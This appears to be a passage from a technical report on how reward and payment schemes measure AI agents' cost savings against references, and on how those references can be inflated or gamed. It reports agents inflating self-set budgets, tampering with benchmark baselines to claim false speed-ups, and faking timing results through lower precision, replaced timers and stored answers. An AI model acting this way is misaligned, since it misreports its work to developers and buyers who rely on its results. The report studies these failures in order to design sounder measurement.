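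Such an experiment could combine the two methods. An experimenter could show the model only the task from each recorded run and ask what the run will cost. One version of the instructions would promise a score for accuracy, another would promise a score for savings relative to the estimate, and a third would contain an unrelated sentence. Because the true costs are already recorded, any difference in the average estimate would have to come from the instructions. A model might behave differently if it realised that the work was already finished, so the experimenter would want to repeat the test with live tasks.

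### Savings measured against a model's own estimate

Some studies of AI productivity already calculate savings from a model's estimates. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude's help. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the time saving was about 80%. Anthropic used the result to measure productivity and doesn't describe training or rewarding a model according to it.

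Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. First, it reworded the question, which changed the estimates little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but a model that always guessed 50% too high would pass the same test. Second, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks whose actual working times had been recorded. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude did fairly well, given that the developers knew the code and had seen similar tasks before.

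Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks, too low for long ones and, overall, more often too high. If Claude estimates 90 minutes for a 60-minute task and a person finishes it with AI in 18, the calculated saving is 80% but the real saving is 70%. Anthropic also notes that it can't see the time people spend checking or finishing the work after the conversation. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and in some cases a loss of time.

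METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, applied a similar method to 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR estimated the time actually spent from when staff typed messages, so only the time without AI came from a model. Staff appeared to finish these tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, a time saving of 33% to 92%.

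METR calls these figures a soft upper limit. It had only 34 human estimates to check GPT-5's against, and in most cases GPT-5's was longer. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated one. The comparison also assumes that people would have done the same work without AI. In one sample of eight code changes, the staff member would have skipped the equivalent of three and a half without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model could estimate the labor for those changes accurately and still overstate the time saved.

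GPT-5 and Claude tended to overestimate human working time in these studies, even though they were not rewarded for high estimates. A high estimate of human working time is therefore poor evidence that a model is gaming a reward, although a high estimate of its own token use would be unusual. If a developer started rewarding a model for the hours it saved, the estimates would already be too high, and a model that supplied them itself could inflate them further.

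### A reported speed-up that came from the benchmark

An agent with write access can also create a false saving by altering the measurement. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with real tools and recorded when they took shortcuts, such as inventing results, copying answers from files they weren't supposed to use, or altering the test.

In one example, an agent is asked to make a program run four times faster. It reports a 5.1-fold speed-up, but a factor of 4.7 comes from changes to the benchmark, including its baseline. Speed-ups multiply, so the program itself is only about 1.09 times as fast. This reduces running time by 8%, rather than the 80% implied by the agent's report.

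This may not have happened in a single run with exactly these numbers. Thaman's main text describes the appendix containing the example as verbatim excerpts, but the appendix calls its traces "synthetic reconstructions" of patterns that recurred across runs. The example is therefore evidence that agents altered benchmarks in this general way, but the figures 4.7 and 5.1 are best read as illustrative.

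In logged runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no prohibited shortcuts on the standard tasks, while OpenAI's o3 took them in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Rates were highest on tasks about improving performance. The average shortcut rate across models and tasks was 6.5%, and 19% of the shortcuts were tampering, so tampering occurred in roughly one run in eighty. Changing a baseline is only one form of tampering.

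Thaman then restricted which files the agents could reach, moved the grading outside their environment and added checks on intermediate steps. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the performance tasks, the grader counted only its own timings towards success, so an inflated report did not help the agent, though it would have helped with a developer who accepted the report without checking it.

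When Thaman made tasks harder by requiring more honest work, without changing the opportunities for cheating, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the models that started at zero are too small to be reliable individually. If tampering increases with difficulty, a developer who checks for it on easy tasks could miss it in an agent for which real savings are hard to achieve.

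## Where relative cost rewards are used in training and payment

Li and colleagues' model could earn more reward by inflating its reference because it wrote that reference itself and a correct answer scored higher for coming in under it. Most other published cost rewards have at most one of these features. Contracts that pay a vendor a share of the savings can have both, if the vendor can influence the figure its fee depends on.

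### Budgets set by a user or trainer

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a token budget in its instructions. For each mathematics problem they drew a budget at random, between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and told the model to think for that many tokens. The first version, L1-Exact, has the reward

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|B - C|$$

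where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Finishing early lowers the score. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and padding it to 2,000 raises the score to 1.

They then trained this model further to produce L1-Max, which treats the budget as a maximum. Its reward is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(B - C) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

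where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses exactly its budget earns 0.5. Each token below the budget adds $\alpha$ until the reward reaches 1, and each token above it subtracts $\alpha$ until the reward reaches 0. Because the penalty for an overrun is gradual, training can still prefer the shorter of two answers that are both too long. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is.

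L1-Max therefore rewards the model for beating its reference, as SelfBudgeter does, but the budget comes from the prompt, so the model can't increase its reward by writing a larger one. L1-Max was about as accurate as the same model trained without a length reward under the same 4,000-token limit, and often used up to half as many tokens as L1-Exact.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also states the budget in the prompt, and inserts eight markers into the answer as it grows so that the model can track the remaining budget. A correct answer earns 0.7, the right format earns 0.15, and length earns up to 0.15. The length reward is highest when the answer uses the whole budget, falls slowly below that point and much faster above it, and reaches zero at 25% over budget. Training began with budgets of 6,000 tokens and reduced them in steps to 2,000. Over those steps, the share of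 answers that finished within 2,000 tokens on a mathematics test rose from 47% to 87%, and accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set one token budget $B$ for the average answer, so hard problems can take more tokens than easy ones. An answer whose length $C$ is over the budget receives a penalty of $\lambda(C - B)/B$, and an answer under it receives none. After each batch, training raises $\lambda$ if the average answer was over the budget and lowers it if not. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the cut-off, which rewarded every token saved below the budget and pushed the model towards extremely short answers. That version uses the plain difference between length and budget, so it penalizes every token.

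With the cut-off, average length across four mathematics tests fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and accuracy from 51.1% to 50.3%. A model trained on the task reward alone used 3,484 tokens and got 48.4% right. With that run as the held-out estimate, the length penalty saved 29% of tokens, compared with 52% when the untrained model is the baseline.

The next table shows what a correct 1,000-token answer would score under each rule as the budget rises. It assumes that L1-Max uses the same $\alpha$ as L1-Exact, 0.0003, and that LACONIC's price is 0.1.

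| Budget | L1-Exact | L1-Max | BudgetThinker | LACONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Only L1-Max gives a higher reward as the budget rises beyond what the answer needs. This is harmless while a user or trainer sets the budget. But if a developer had a planning agent set the budgets for several L1-Max workers and rewarded the planner with the workers' scores, the inflation problem would return, because the planner would get a higher reward for setting larger budgets.

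### Estimates that only guide the work

A model can also estimate its own token budget without any reward depending on the estimate. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TALE-EP, which prompts a model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a question needs, then adds that number to the prompt as a limit. TALE-EP involves no training. It cut token use by 67% on average and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

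In TALE-EP, an estimate that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens on a word problem without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues think the model stops following a limit it can't meet and goes back to longer reasoning. Current models mostly underestimate their token use, so low estimates are a more likely problem for TALE-EP than inflated ones. If a developer rewarded the model for finishing below its estimate, the incentive would be the same as in SelfBudgeter.

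A second version, TALE-PT, trains the model on short solutions found by a search. The search starts from the length of the model's normal answer and keeps halving the token budget as long as the answer stays correct and actual token use keeps falling. Because the search finishes before training begins, the model cannot lengthen its normal answers to get a looser target.

### Tool calls compared with the fewest so far

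An agent's searches and program runs may use more resources than the reasoning around them. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning as a primary way to teach agents to balance success against this resource use.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, compare the number of tool calls in an answer with the fewest calls that have so far led the model to a correct answer to the same question. If $m$ is the number of calls in the new answer and $n$ is that record, the reward for a correct answer simplifies to

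$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m + n}\right) \quad \text{for } n > 0$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the model has already answered the question correctly without any tool, $n$ is 0 and the reward becomes $\cos\big(\pi m/(2m + c)\big)$. The constant $c$ is the maximum number of calls, which was four in the search experiments. The table gives the reward for a correct answer.

| Calls used | Record of 0 | Record of 1 | Record of 2 |
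|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | New record |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Wang and colleagues multiply the efficiency score by correctness because, when they added the two instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

OTC's record, like HAPO's record of the shortest answer, can only fall. HAPO gives extra reward for beating the record, while OTC's highest reward is 1, which an answer earns by matching it. OTC includes the current group of answers when it finds the minimum, so an answer that sets a new record also earns 1. A model that starts with four calls and later drops to one therefore earns no more than a model that uses one call throughout.

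The record can still be higher than necessary. If every correct answer to a question uses four calls, they all earn the full reward, and the comparison gives the model no incentive to use fewer. This doesn't produce a manufactured saving, but the developer pays for unnecessary calls until a correct answer happens to use fewer.

As in HAPO, a lucky guess can also set the record too low, and a correct guess without a search sets it to 0. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with one search and 70% of the time without searching. Searching then earns 0.69 on average and guessing earns 0.70, so the reward slightly favours guessing, which saves one search but is ten percentage points less accurate.

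On two sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model made about 70% fewer calls than Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correctness. On one of them, HotpotQA, calls fell from 3.7 per question to 1.0 and accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.6%. On Bamboogle, a test outside the training data, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Part of the reduction in calls may have come from the prompt, which Wang and colleagues changed to tell the model to use tools only when necessary.

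*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims, offers a cleaner comparison because it adds OTC's efficiency term and keeps the other rewards fixed. Tool calls per example fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and accuracy rose by four to five percentage points on two tests. In that setting, the efficiency term seems to have removed calls that weren't helping.

### A fixed number of calls for each task

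In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to references computed from the model's own attempts because these change as the model does. They set a budget for each task before training. A separate judge model reduces a recorded successful run from a public dataset to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the budget. A second check tests whether that budget is realistic.

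For a correct answer, the reward at the standard setting is

$$1 + 0.5\tanh(1 - u)$$

where $u$ is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the agent failed to collect. Repeated calls count twice. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the reward always stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

This reward does increase when an agent uses fewer calls than its reference budget. An agent that collects all the evidence in two calls earns 1.23 if the budget is four and 1.32 if it is eight. Ye and colleagues argue that an error in the budget changes how strongly training discourages calls, but not whether it discourages them. This is right for a fixed budget, but an agent that could choose its budget would choose a large one, so the method depends on preventing the agent from influencing the recorded runs or the judge.

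At the low-effort setting, their 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on GAIA, a test of long tasks with tools, rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, while its average number of calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2. They also trained a model of the same size with their own implementation of OTC. After 300 steps, it made only 0.01 calls per attempt during training. Smaller models trained with OTC did not collapse this way.

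The moving reference may not have caused the collapse. Ye and colleagues' method also gives partial credit for evidence and adds a recorded successful run to each group, and either could have prevented a collapse. Ye and colleagues also describe OTC's reference as the minimum within the group, whereas Wang and colleagues used the minimum across all training so far.

### How common the risky combination is

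The reference can also be a frozen model's answers, as in O1-Pruner, or the model's other answers to the same question, as in group-based length rewards.

| Method | Reference | Can the agent raise it within an episode? | Does beating it pay? | Inflation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | Budget in the prompt | No | No | Low |
| L1-Max | Budget in the prompt | No | Yes | Low unless an agent writes the prompt |
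| BudgetThinker | Budget set by the trainer | No | No | Low |
| LACONIC | Average budget set by the trainer | No | No | Low |
| CARE-PO | Budget from a recorded run | No | Yes | Low while the agent can't reach the records |
| O1-Pruner | Frozen model's answers | No | Yes | Low, though the reference may be loose |
| Group-based length rewards | Other answers in the group | Not with its own answer alone | Yes | Low for one answer, but the group can drift |
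| OTC | Fewest calls so far | No, it can only fall | No, matching it pays in full | Low |
| HAPO | Shortest correct answer so far | No, it can only fall | Yes | Low |
| TALE-EP | The model's estimate | Yes | No reward | None until someone adds a reward |
| ROI-Reasoning | The model's declared range | Yes | No | Low |
| Think in Blocks | The model's declared number of blocks | Yes | No | Low |
| SelfBudgeter | The model's declared budget | Yes | Yes | High, and its developers reported inflation |

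Seven of the thirteen methods use a fixed reference or one taken from other answers in the group. Four use a figure that the model states, and of those only SelfBudgeter rewards the model for beating it. Self-declared references are probably less common among methods overall, because some of these thirteen were chosen for their relevance to inflation. The number of published methods is also weak evidence of how many deployed models each one has trained.

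### What developers disclose

Some developers document rewards based on a token budget. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training on both L1 rewards, with budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens stated in the prompt. The model trained for about 300 steps to match the budget, then for about 100 steps to stay under it. The trainers chose the budgets, so the model could not inflate them.

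*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the published training of DeepSeek-R1. The model's rule-based rewards covered accuracy, format and, later, staying in one language. A final stage also used learned reward models, which can favour shorter or longer answers even without an explicit rule about length.

Marjanović and colleagues describe the implementation details of OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as unknown, so it is unclear whether those developers used a cost reference, or which kind. The lack of disclosure doesn't show whether their rewards are risky or safe. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have different rewards.

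A product's effort setting doesn't show how the developer trained the model either, because the setting could work through the prompt alone, through training, or through both. Ye and colleagues added a low-effort tag to the prompt of a 9-billion-parameter model they had not yet trained, and its average calls on GAIA fell from 8.3 to 7.0. After training with the tag, the average was 3.4.

### Paying for an agent's work

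The same questions of who sets the reference and who gains if it is high apply when a company pays a vendor for an agent's work. The answers below follow from the payment formulas, but a contract's exact terms, especially how it measures the reference, could change them.

| Payment | Reference | Who sets it | Who gains if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | None | Nobody | Nobody, but the provider earns more from higher usage |
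| Fixed price per outcome | The agreed price | Buyer and vendor | The vendor |
| Share of savings | Earlier cost, or an estimate of the cost without the agent | Buyer and vendor, often from one side's data | The vendor |

Under a fixed price, the vendor keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains from every real saving. Using more tokens during the contract only reduces its profit. But if the buyer bases the next contract's price on the vendor's reported costs, past usage becomes the reference for that price, and the vendor has a reason to let costs rise before renewal.

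A shared-savings contract creates a stronger incentive to inflate the reference cost against which savings are measured. Suppose a company's work would cost 100,000 dollars a month without the agent, the agent reduces that to 80,000, and the vendor receives a quarter of the measured saving. With an accurate reference, the vendor earns 5,000. With a reference of 120,000, the vendor earns 10,000, which is half of the real saving. With a reference of 200,000, the vendor earns 30,000, which is more than the real saving of 20,000, so the company would have been better off without the agent.

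The problem is worse if the vendor's own agent did the work during the baseline period and billed by the token. Each extra dollar spent in that period earns the vendor a dollar of revenue immediately and, if the vendor receives a quarter of the savings, another three dollars in fees over the following year. The buyer has the opposite incentive, since it pays less if the baseline period looks cheap.

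There is little evidence on how such payments change an agent's behaviour. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated employees supervising a coding agent, with language models in both roles. They told some simulated employees to keep asking for more work, and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost and then stop. On software repairs, the first group succeeded 48.8% of the time and used 21,100 tokens per task, while the second succeeded 48.2% of the time and used 9,400. On hard tasks, stopping early reduced success from 39.8% to 25.0%.

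These results show what happens when a supervisor follows each instruction, but not whether a payment rule would lead to the same behaviour. When the prompts stated only the objective, without rules about when to continue, the gain in efficiency was small and could have been due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also propose a payment rule called OutcomeShare. The provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of verified work, and an employee who approves defective work is fined. The expected fine equals the damage from the defect, so the employee has the right incentive to check. The payments don't depend on earlier costs, so nobody can gain by inflating them. However, they do depend on the value assigned to each completed task, so both the provider and the employee would gain if that value were too high.

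In their simulated accounts, the firm lost $5,429 a week under token billing with heavy usage and earned $275 a week under OutcomeShare with economical usage. The employee withheld work that seemed likely to be wrong, which kept most defects from reaching the firm but also held back some correct work. The profit depends on assumed task values and wages, and the uncertainty range includes a loss. Xu and colleagues cite related theoretical work by Lobel, Sun and Wu on charging for usage or for success, and by Sreenivas and Larson on contracts when the agent's choice of model and effort matters.

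### Internal token allowances

Companies also limit their own employees' use of AI. Uber's monthly cap and Apple's daily allowance are reportedly flat amounts, so an employee can't raise a personal limit just by spending more. Xu and colleagues cite a June 2026 report in The Information that Meta, where employees had competed on a usage leaderboard, planned to limit spending on tokens, but don't mention a limit based on past use.

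An allowance based on past use would be a prior-usage reference even if nobody were paid for staying below it. Suppose a company sets next month's allowance equal to this month's spending. An employee who needs 400 dollars of tokens now but expects to need 1,000 next month has a reason to spend 1,000 in both months, which would waste 600 dollars. An agent working on one project for several months would have the same incentive if its reward depended on finishing the second month's work.

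## External references and held-out estimates

A developer or buyer who can't rely on an agent's own cost estimate or past usage can use an external reference or a held-out estimate instead. External references are easy to obtain and hard to manipulate, but they go out of date. Held-out estimates reflect changes in the work, though they are noisy and require extra runs or data.

### A frozen copy of the model

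O1-Pruner, a method for shortening a reasoning model's answers, takes its reference from a frozen copy of the same model. The copy first answers each question several times, and the developer records the average length $B$ and the share of correct answers $p_0$. An answer of length $C$ then earns

$$\frac{B}{C} - 1 + \lambda\,(A - p_0)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy counts. The model can't raise $B$, because the copy that determined it no longer changes.

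The first part of the reward is the saving divided by the actual cost, so it has no upper limit. Suppose the frozen copy averages 2,000 tokens on a question and gets it right 60% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 400 | 2.8 |

A very short wrong answer scores higher than a good correct one. A larger $\lambda$ makes this rarer but never rules it out. Multiplying the saving by correctness, as OTC does, would rule it out. Freezing the reference prevents inflation but doesn't stop a model from saving tokens by doing worse work.

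A loose reference also increases the reward for shortening an answer relative to the reward for getting it right. If $B$ were 4,000, cutting an answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 would add 2 to the reward instead of 1, while a correct answer would still add the same amount. The model would therefore have more reason to risk a mistake on questions where the frozen copy gave a needlessly long answer.

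### A physical limit

Hardware can provide a firmer reference. A program that has to do a known number of calculations and move a known amount of data can't finish before the chip has had time to do both. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, used this fact to score programs that AI agents write for NVIDIA's graphics chips. The benchmark has 235 problems, drawn from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for speed of light, the engineers' term for the shortest possible running time:

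$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{calculations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

A tool derives both quantities from an ordinary version of the program and the chip's specifications. For one step of a language model, it gives a minimum time of 0.06 milliseconds, with calculation as the bottleneck.

Most earlier benchmarks reward an agent for writing programs that run faster than existing software. In SOL-ExecBench's tests, this speed-up was almost unrelated to how close a program came to the hardware limit (correlation 0.10). A program could run ten times faster than the existing version and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. The existing versions are written mainly to be readable and portable, so a large speed-up may only mean that the existing version was slow, even if nobody slowed it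 down on purpose.

The SOL score still includes a software baseline, however. If $T_k$ is the new program's running time and $T_b$ the baseline's, the score is

$$\frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

This score is 1 for a program that runs at the hardware limit and 0.5 for one that matches the baseline. If the limit is 50 microseconds, a program that runs in 100 microseconds scores 0.50 against a baseline of 100, 0.67 against 150 and 0.75 against 200. An agent that could slow the baseline would therefore still raise its score.

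Lin, Modi and colleagues produce the baselines with an AI optimiser, keep them private, and have people review any proposed new one. They may replace a baseline when a faster program appears, which would bring back a mild ratchet effect for an agent whose own programs become the next baselines. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, combine a software baseline and a hardware limit in a similar way for Huawei's chips, and offer the result as a reward signal for agents. They keep a dated version of each baseline and plan a tool for refreshing it, because an outdated baseline would overstate the speed-up.

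A hardware limit also makes some false results easy to spot. If a program appears to run faster than the limit, either the limit or the measurement is wrong, and Lin, Modi and colleagues investigate both possibilities. The limit can be wrong because the tool accounts only for the size of the data, not for shortcuts that depend on the data's values.

Even with a sound reference, an agent can manipulate the measurement of actual cost. Lin, Modi and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for cheating. In 259 of them, the agent did the calculations at lower precision and converted the result back. Others replaced the timing functions (134), hid work where the timer wouldn't record it (100) or returned a stored answer (67). All of these make $C$ look smaller without changing the reference.

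This kind of limit can serve as a reference for running time but not for token use, because nobody knows the fewest tokens a model needs to repair a program.

### Problems with a fixed reference

An agent may soon beat a fixed reference, and whether the reference still affects training after that depends on the reward. LACONIC doesn't penalize answers below its budget, so the budget has no effect on a model that always stays under it. But O1-Pruner's ratio keeps rising as answers get shorter, however old the reference is.

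A buyer who pays for savings has a more persistent problem, which is that the reference goes out of date. Suppose an agent cuts the tokens it uses on a task from 1,000 to 600, and a year later a better search tool lets any agent do the task with 600. If the reference is still 1,000, the buyer credits the agent with saving 400 tokens on every task, although it would now use only 600 without the reward. If the buyer lowers the reference because the agent did well, the ratchet effect returns. The buyer could instead announce a schedule of reductions at the start, say 5% a quarter, that doesn't depend on the agent's results. The reference may then fall too slowly or too fast, but the agent has no reason to hold back savings.

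Fixed references also tend to be least reliable on hard tasks. If the frozen model fails, its usage doesn't show how much a successful attempt would have required. The model may have given up early, which makes the reference too low, or repeated steps without making progress, which makes it too high. SelfBudgeter drops its cap in these cases, so the questions that most need a reference don't have one.

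Nabi and colleagues set their caps carefully, using separate tasks, but still misjudged what the work needed. Their original rule would have set caps too low for a single call to the model on seven of eleven calibration tasks in one set. They replaced the rule, then had to raise one of the new caps because 24 of 164 tasks still couldn't start. These errors did not come from agents gaming the caps. They recorded each change before looking at the results it affected, which at least rules out choosing a cap for the results it produced.

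Finally, an agent may be able to choose its tasks. References that are right on average are too high for some tasks and too low for others, and an agent that can tell the difference will prefer tasks whose references are too high. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If the agent picks the task with the largest overestimate, its reference is too high by an average of $0.56s$ when it chooses from two tasks, $1.16s$ from five, and $1.54s$ from ten. When $s$ is 300 tokens, an agent that picks one task from five gets an average of nearly 350 tokens of credit without saving anything. Assigning tasks at random removes this advantage, as does scoring the agent on the whole queue if declined tasks count against it.

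### Running an unrewarded copy

A developer can measure the cost without the reward by giving some of the work to a copy of the agent that doesn't receive one:

1. Fix the list of tasks and the test that each result must pass.
2. Draw a tenth of the tasks at random.
3. Give those tasks to a copy whose instructions don't mention the reward. If the agent trained on the reward, use a version from before that training.
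4. Give the other tasks to the rewarded agent.
5. Compare the average costs of the two groups, along with their pass rates.

The copy works on this month's tasks with this month's tools, so its costs change when the work changes. Holding back a tenth of the tasks is fairly cheap. If the rewarded agent really saves 20%, the developer loses that saving on a tenth of the work, which is 2% of what the whole list would have cost without the saving.

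The bigger difficulty is precision. Suppose tasks cost 1,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. With 100 held-out tasks and 900 rewarded ones, the standard error of the difference in averages is

$$1{,}000\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{900}} \approx 105$$

A true saving of 200 tokens is less than two standard errors, so the developer could barely tell it from chance. With ten times as many tasks, the standard error falls to 33 tokens.

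Running both agents on the same tasks is more precise, because differences between easy and hard tasks cancel out. If token use on a single task has a standard deviation of 350 from run to run, 100 pairs give the average difference a standard error of about 50 tokens. But the developer has to pay for each task twice, and both runs have to start from the same files.

### Predicting cost from the task

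When extra runs are too expensive, the developer can fit a statistical model to other agents' records. The model might predict how many tokens a new task will need from the length of the request, the size of the code base and the type of task. The developer tests the model on tasks that weren't used to fit it, then freezes it before the rewarded work begins.

Agents differ widely in how many tokens they use on identical work, so a prediction fitted to other agents can be wrong by a large factor for the agent being rewarded. A few hundred unrewarded runs of that agent would correct the prediction, as long as they took place before anyone announced the reward.

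The agent must not be able to change the features used to predict cost. If it writes its own job descriptions, it can make them longer. If it can split one job into three, it may receive three predicted costs for work that needed only one. Using the customer's original request avoids this, but such requests are often vague and probably predict cost less well than a plan the agent writes after looking at the code.

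Prediction errors also need checking for each type of task. A model that overestimates the cost of database work by 40% and underestimates everything else may still be right on average across the data it was fitted to. But it will overstate the savings of any agent that mostly gets database work, whether or not the agent chose it.

### What has to stay separate

Both procedures fail if the rewarded agent can influence the estimate. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the unrewarded copy's logs, and the developer shouldn't reward or train the estimator on the resulting savings. Otherwise training could reinforce high estimates, as it reinforced large budgets in SelfBudgeter, even though a separate model writes the estimates. BAGEN's method of asking about recorded runs helps check an estimator, because the true cost is fixed before the estimator answers.

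Shared files and memory are easier to overlook. If the rewarded agent leaves useful notes that the copy reads, the copy needs fewer tokens and the measured saving shrinks. If the agent leaves untidy code, the copy needs more tokens to work through it and the measured saving grows. Giving each its own set of files prevents both effects.

A developer who measures a baseline period should finish it before announcing the reward, because even a hint that savings will count could lead the agent to pad its usage. Secrecy probably works only once, since a vendor will recognize the purpose of a second baseline period, as will a model with a memory of the first. Drawing tasks at random throughout the scheme avoids the need for a baseline period.

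The random draw should also happen after the task list is closed and out of the agent's sight. An agent that knew which tasks were held out could make them harder, for example by leaving them until the code had become more complicated. Nabi and colleagues chose their calibration tasks by position in a list, taking every third task from one set and every sixth from the other, and fixed this rule before running any model. That is enough for an experiment in which nobody gains from the choice, but in a payment scheme the vendor could use a predictable rule to work out which tasks set its reference.

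### How noise earns a reward

Even an unbiased estimate leads to overpayment if the payer rewards savings and ignores overspending. Suppose an agent saves nothing, and the estimated saving has a normal error with standard deviation $s$. Half the time the error is negative and the agent gets nothing. In the other half it averages about $0.8s$, so the average payment is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4s$$

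Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, which gives a rough value for $s$. If the logarithm of the cost is normally distributed, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 35% of the average. An agent that saves nothing on a 1,000-token task would then earn credit for about 140 tokens on average, even if the reference were exactly right. If the reference came from a single held-out run, the credit would rise to about 190 tokens, because the reference would vary as well as the agent's usage.

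In the extreme cases, where the gap is thirtyfold, costs are too skewed for the formula above. Under the same assumption about logarithms, the payment for no saving would be about 59% of the average cost. The worst cases among 500 problems are partly due to chance, so the usual spread on those problems is probably smaller. Still, a buyer who pays for each task separately could spend a lot on random variation.

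A savings-only rule also weakens the incentive to save. If the true saving is $m$, the expected payment is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The table uses $s = 350$ and gives the average credit per task under three rules.

| Payment rule | Wastes 100 tokens | Saves nothing | Saves 100 tokens |
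|---|---|---|---|
| Each task, savings only | 95 | 140 | 195 |
| Average over 100 tasks, savings only | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Each task, with overspending deducted | −100 | 0 | 100 |

Under the first rule, an agent that wastes 100 tokens on every task still earns credit for 95. Saving 100 tokens adds only 55 to the credit it would earn for saving none.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so rewarding the agent on its average over 100 tasks cuts the credit for noise from 140 to 14. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tasks share. If the estimator is 10% too high on every task, the average estimate will also be 10% too high, however many tasks are included.

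Deducting overspending removes the problem when the estimate is unbiased. This is easy in training, since a reward can be negative. A vendor may refuse a contract under which it sometimes owes the customer money, particularly if a few runs can cost thirty times the usual amount. The contract could instead carry losses forward and set them against later savings, which in effect averages over a longer period. The buyer could also pay only for the part of a saving above $s$. An agent that saves nothing then earns about $0.08s$ instead of $0.4s$, but small real savings also earn almost nothing.

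The savings-only rule also rewards erratic token use. Against an exact reference, an agent that always uses 1,000 tokens earns nothing, while one that averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500 earns about 200 per task. Training on this reward could therefore favour an agent that gambles between using very few tokens and using very many.

### Electricity rebates in Anaheim

From June to October 2005, an electricity utility in Anaheim, California, offered some households a rebate that paid only for using less electricity at peak hours on selected days. The size of the rebate depended on a reference level for each customer. The study covered 123 customers, including a control group that was not offered the rebate.

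Wolak (2006), in *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, found that customers offered payment for using less used 12% less than the control group during peak hours on the selected days, with larger cuts on hotter days. But the utility paid for almost seven times the reduction Wolak estimated from this comparison, so by that estimate about 85% of the reductions it rewarded were not savings.

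Wolak attributes the gap to an overly generous method of setting the reference. Random variation in usage probably contributed, since a household that happened to be away on a selected day would have earned a rebate, while one that used more than usual paid no penalty.

Customers may also have raised their references, though the evidence is indirect. Much of the 12% saving arose because customers with the offer used more than the control group on ordinary days. Padding would produce this pattern if ordinary days set the reference. It could also be a chance difference between two small groups, and Wolak found no significant difference on the days just before and after the selected ones. If the offer did raise ordinary use, the true saving was smaller than 12%, because the analysis compared each household with its own usual level. A control group doesn't fully correct for a baseline that customers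 raise after learning about the reward.

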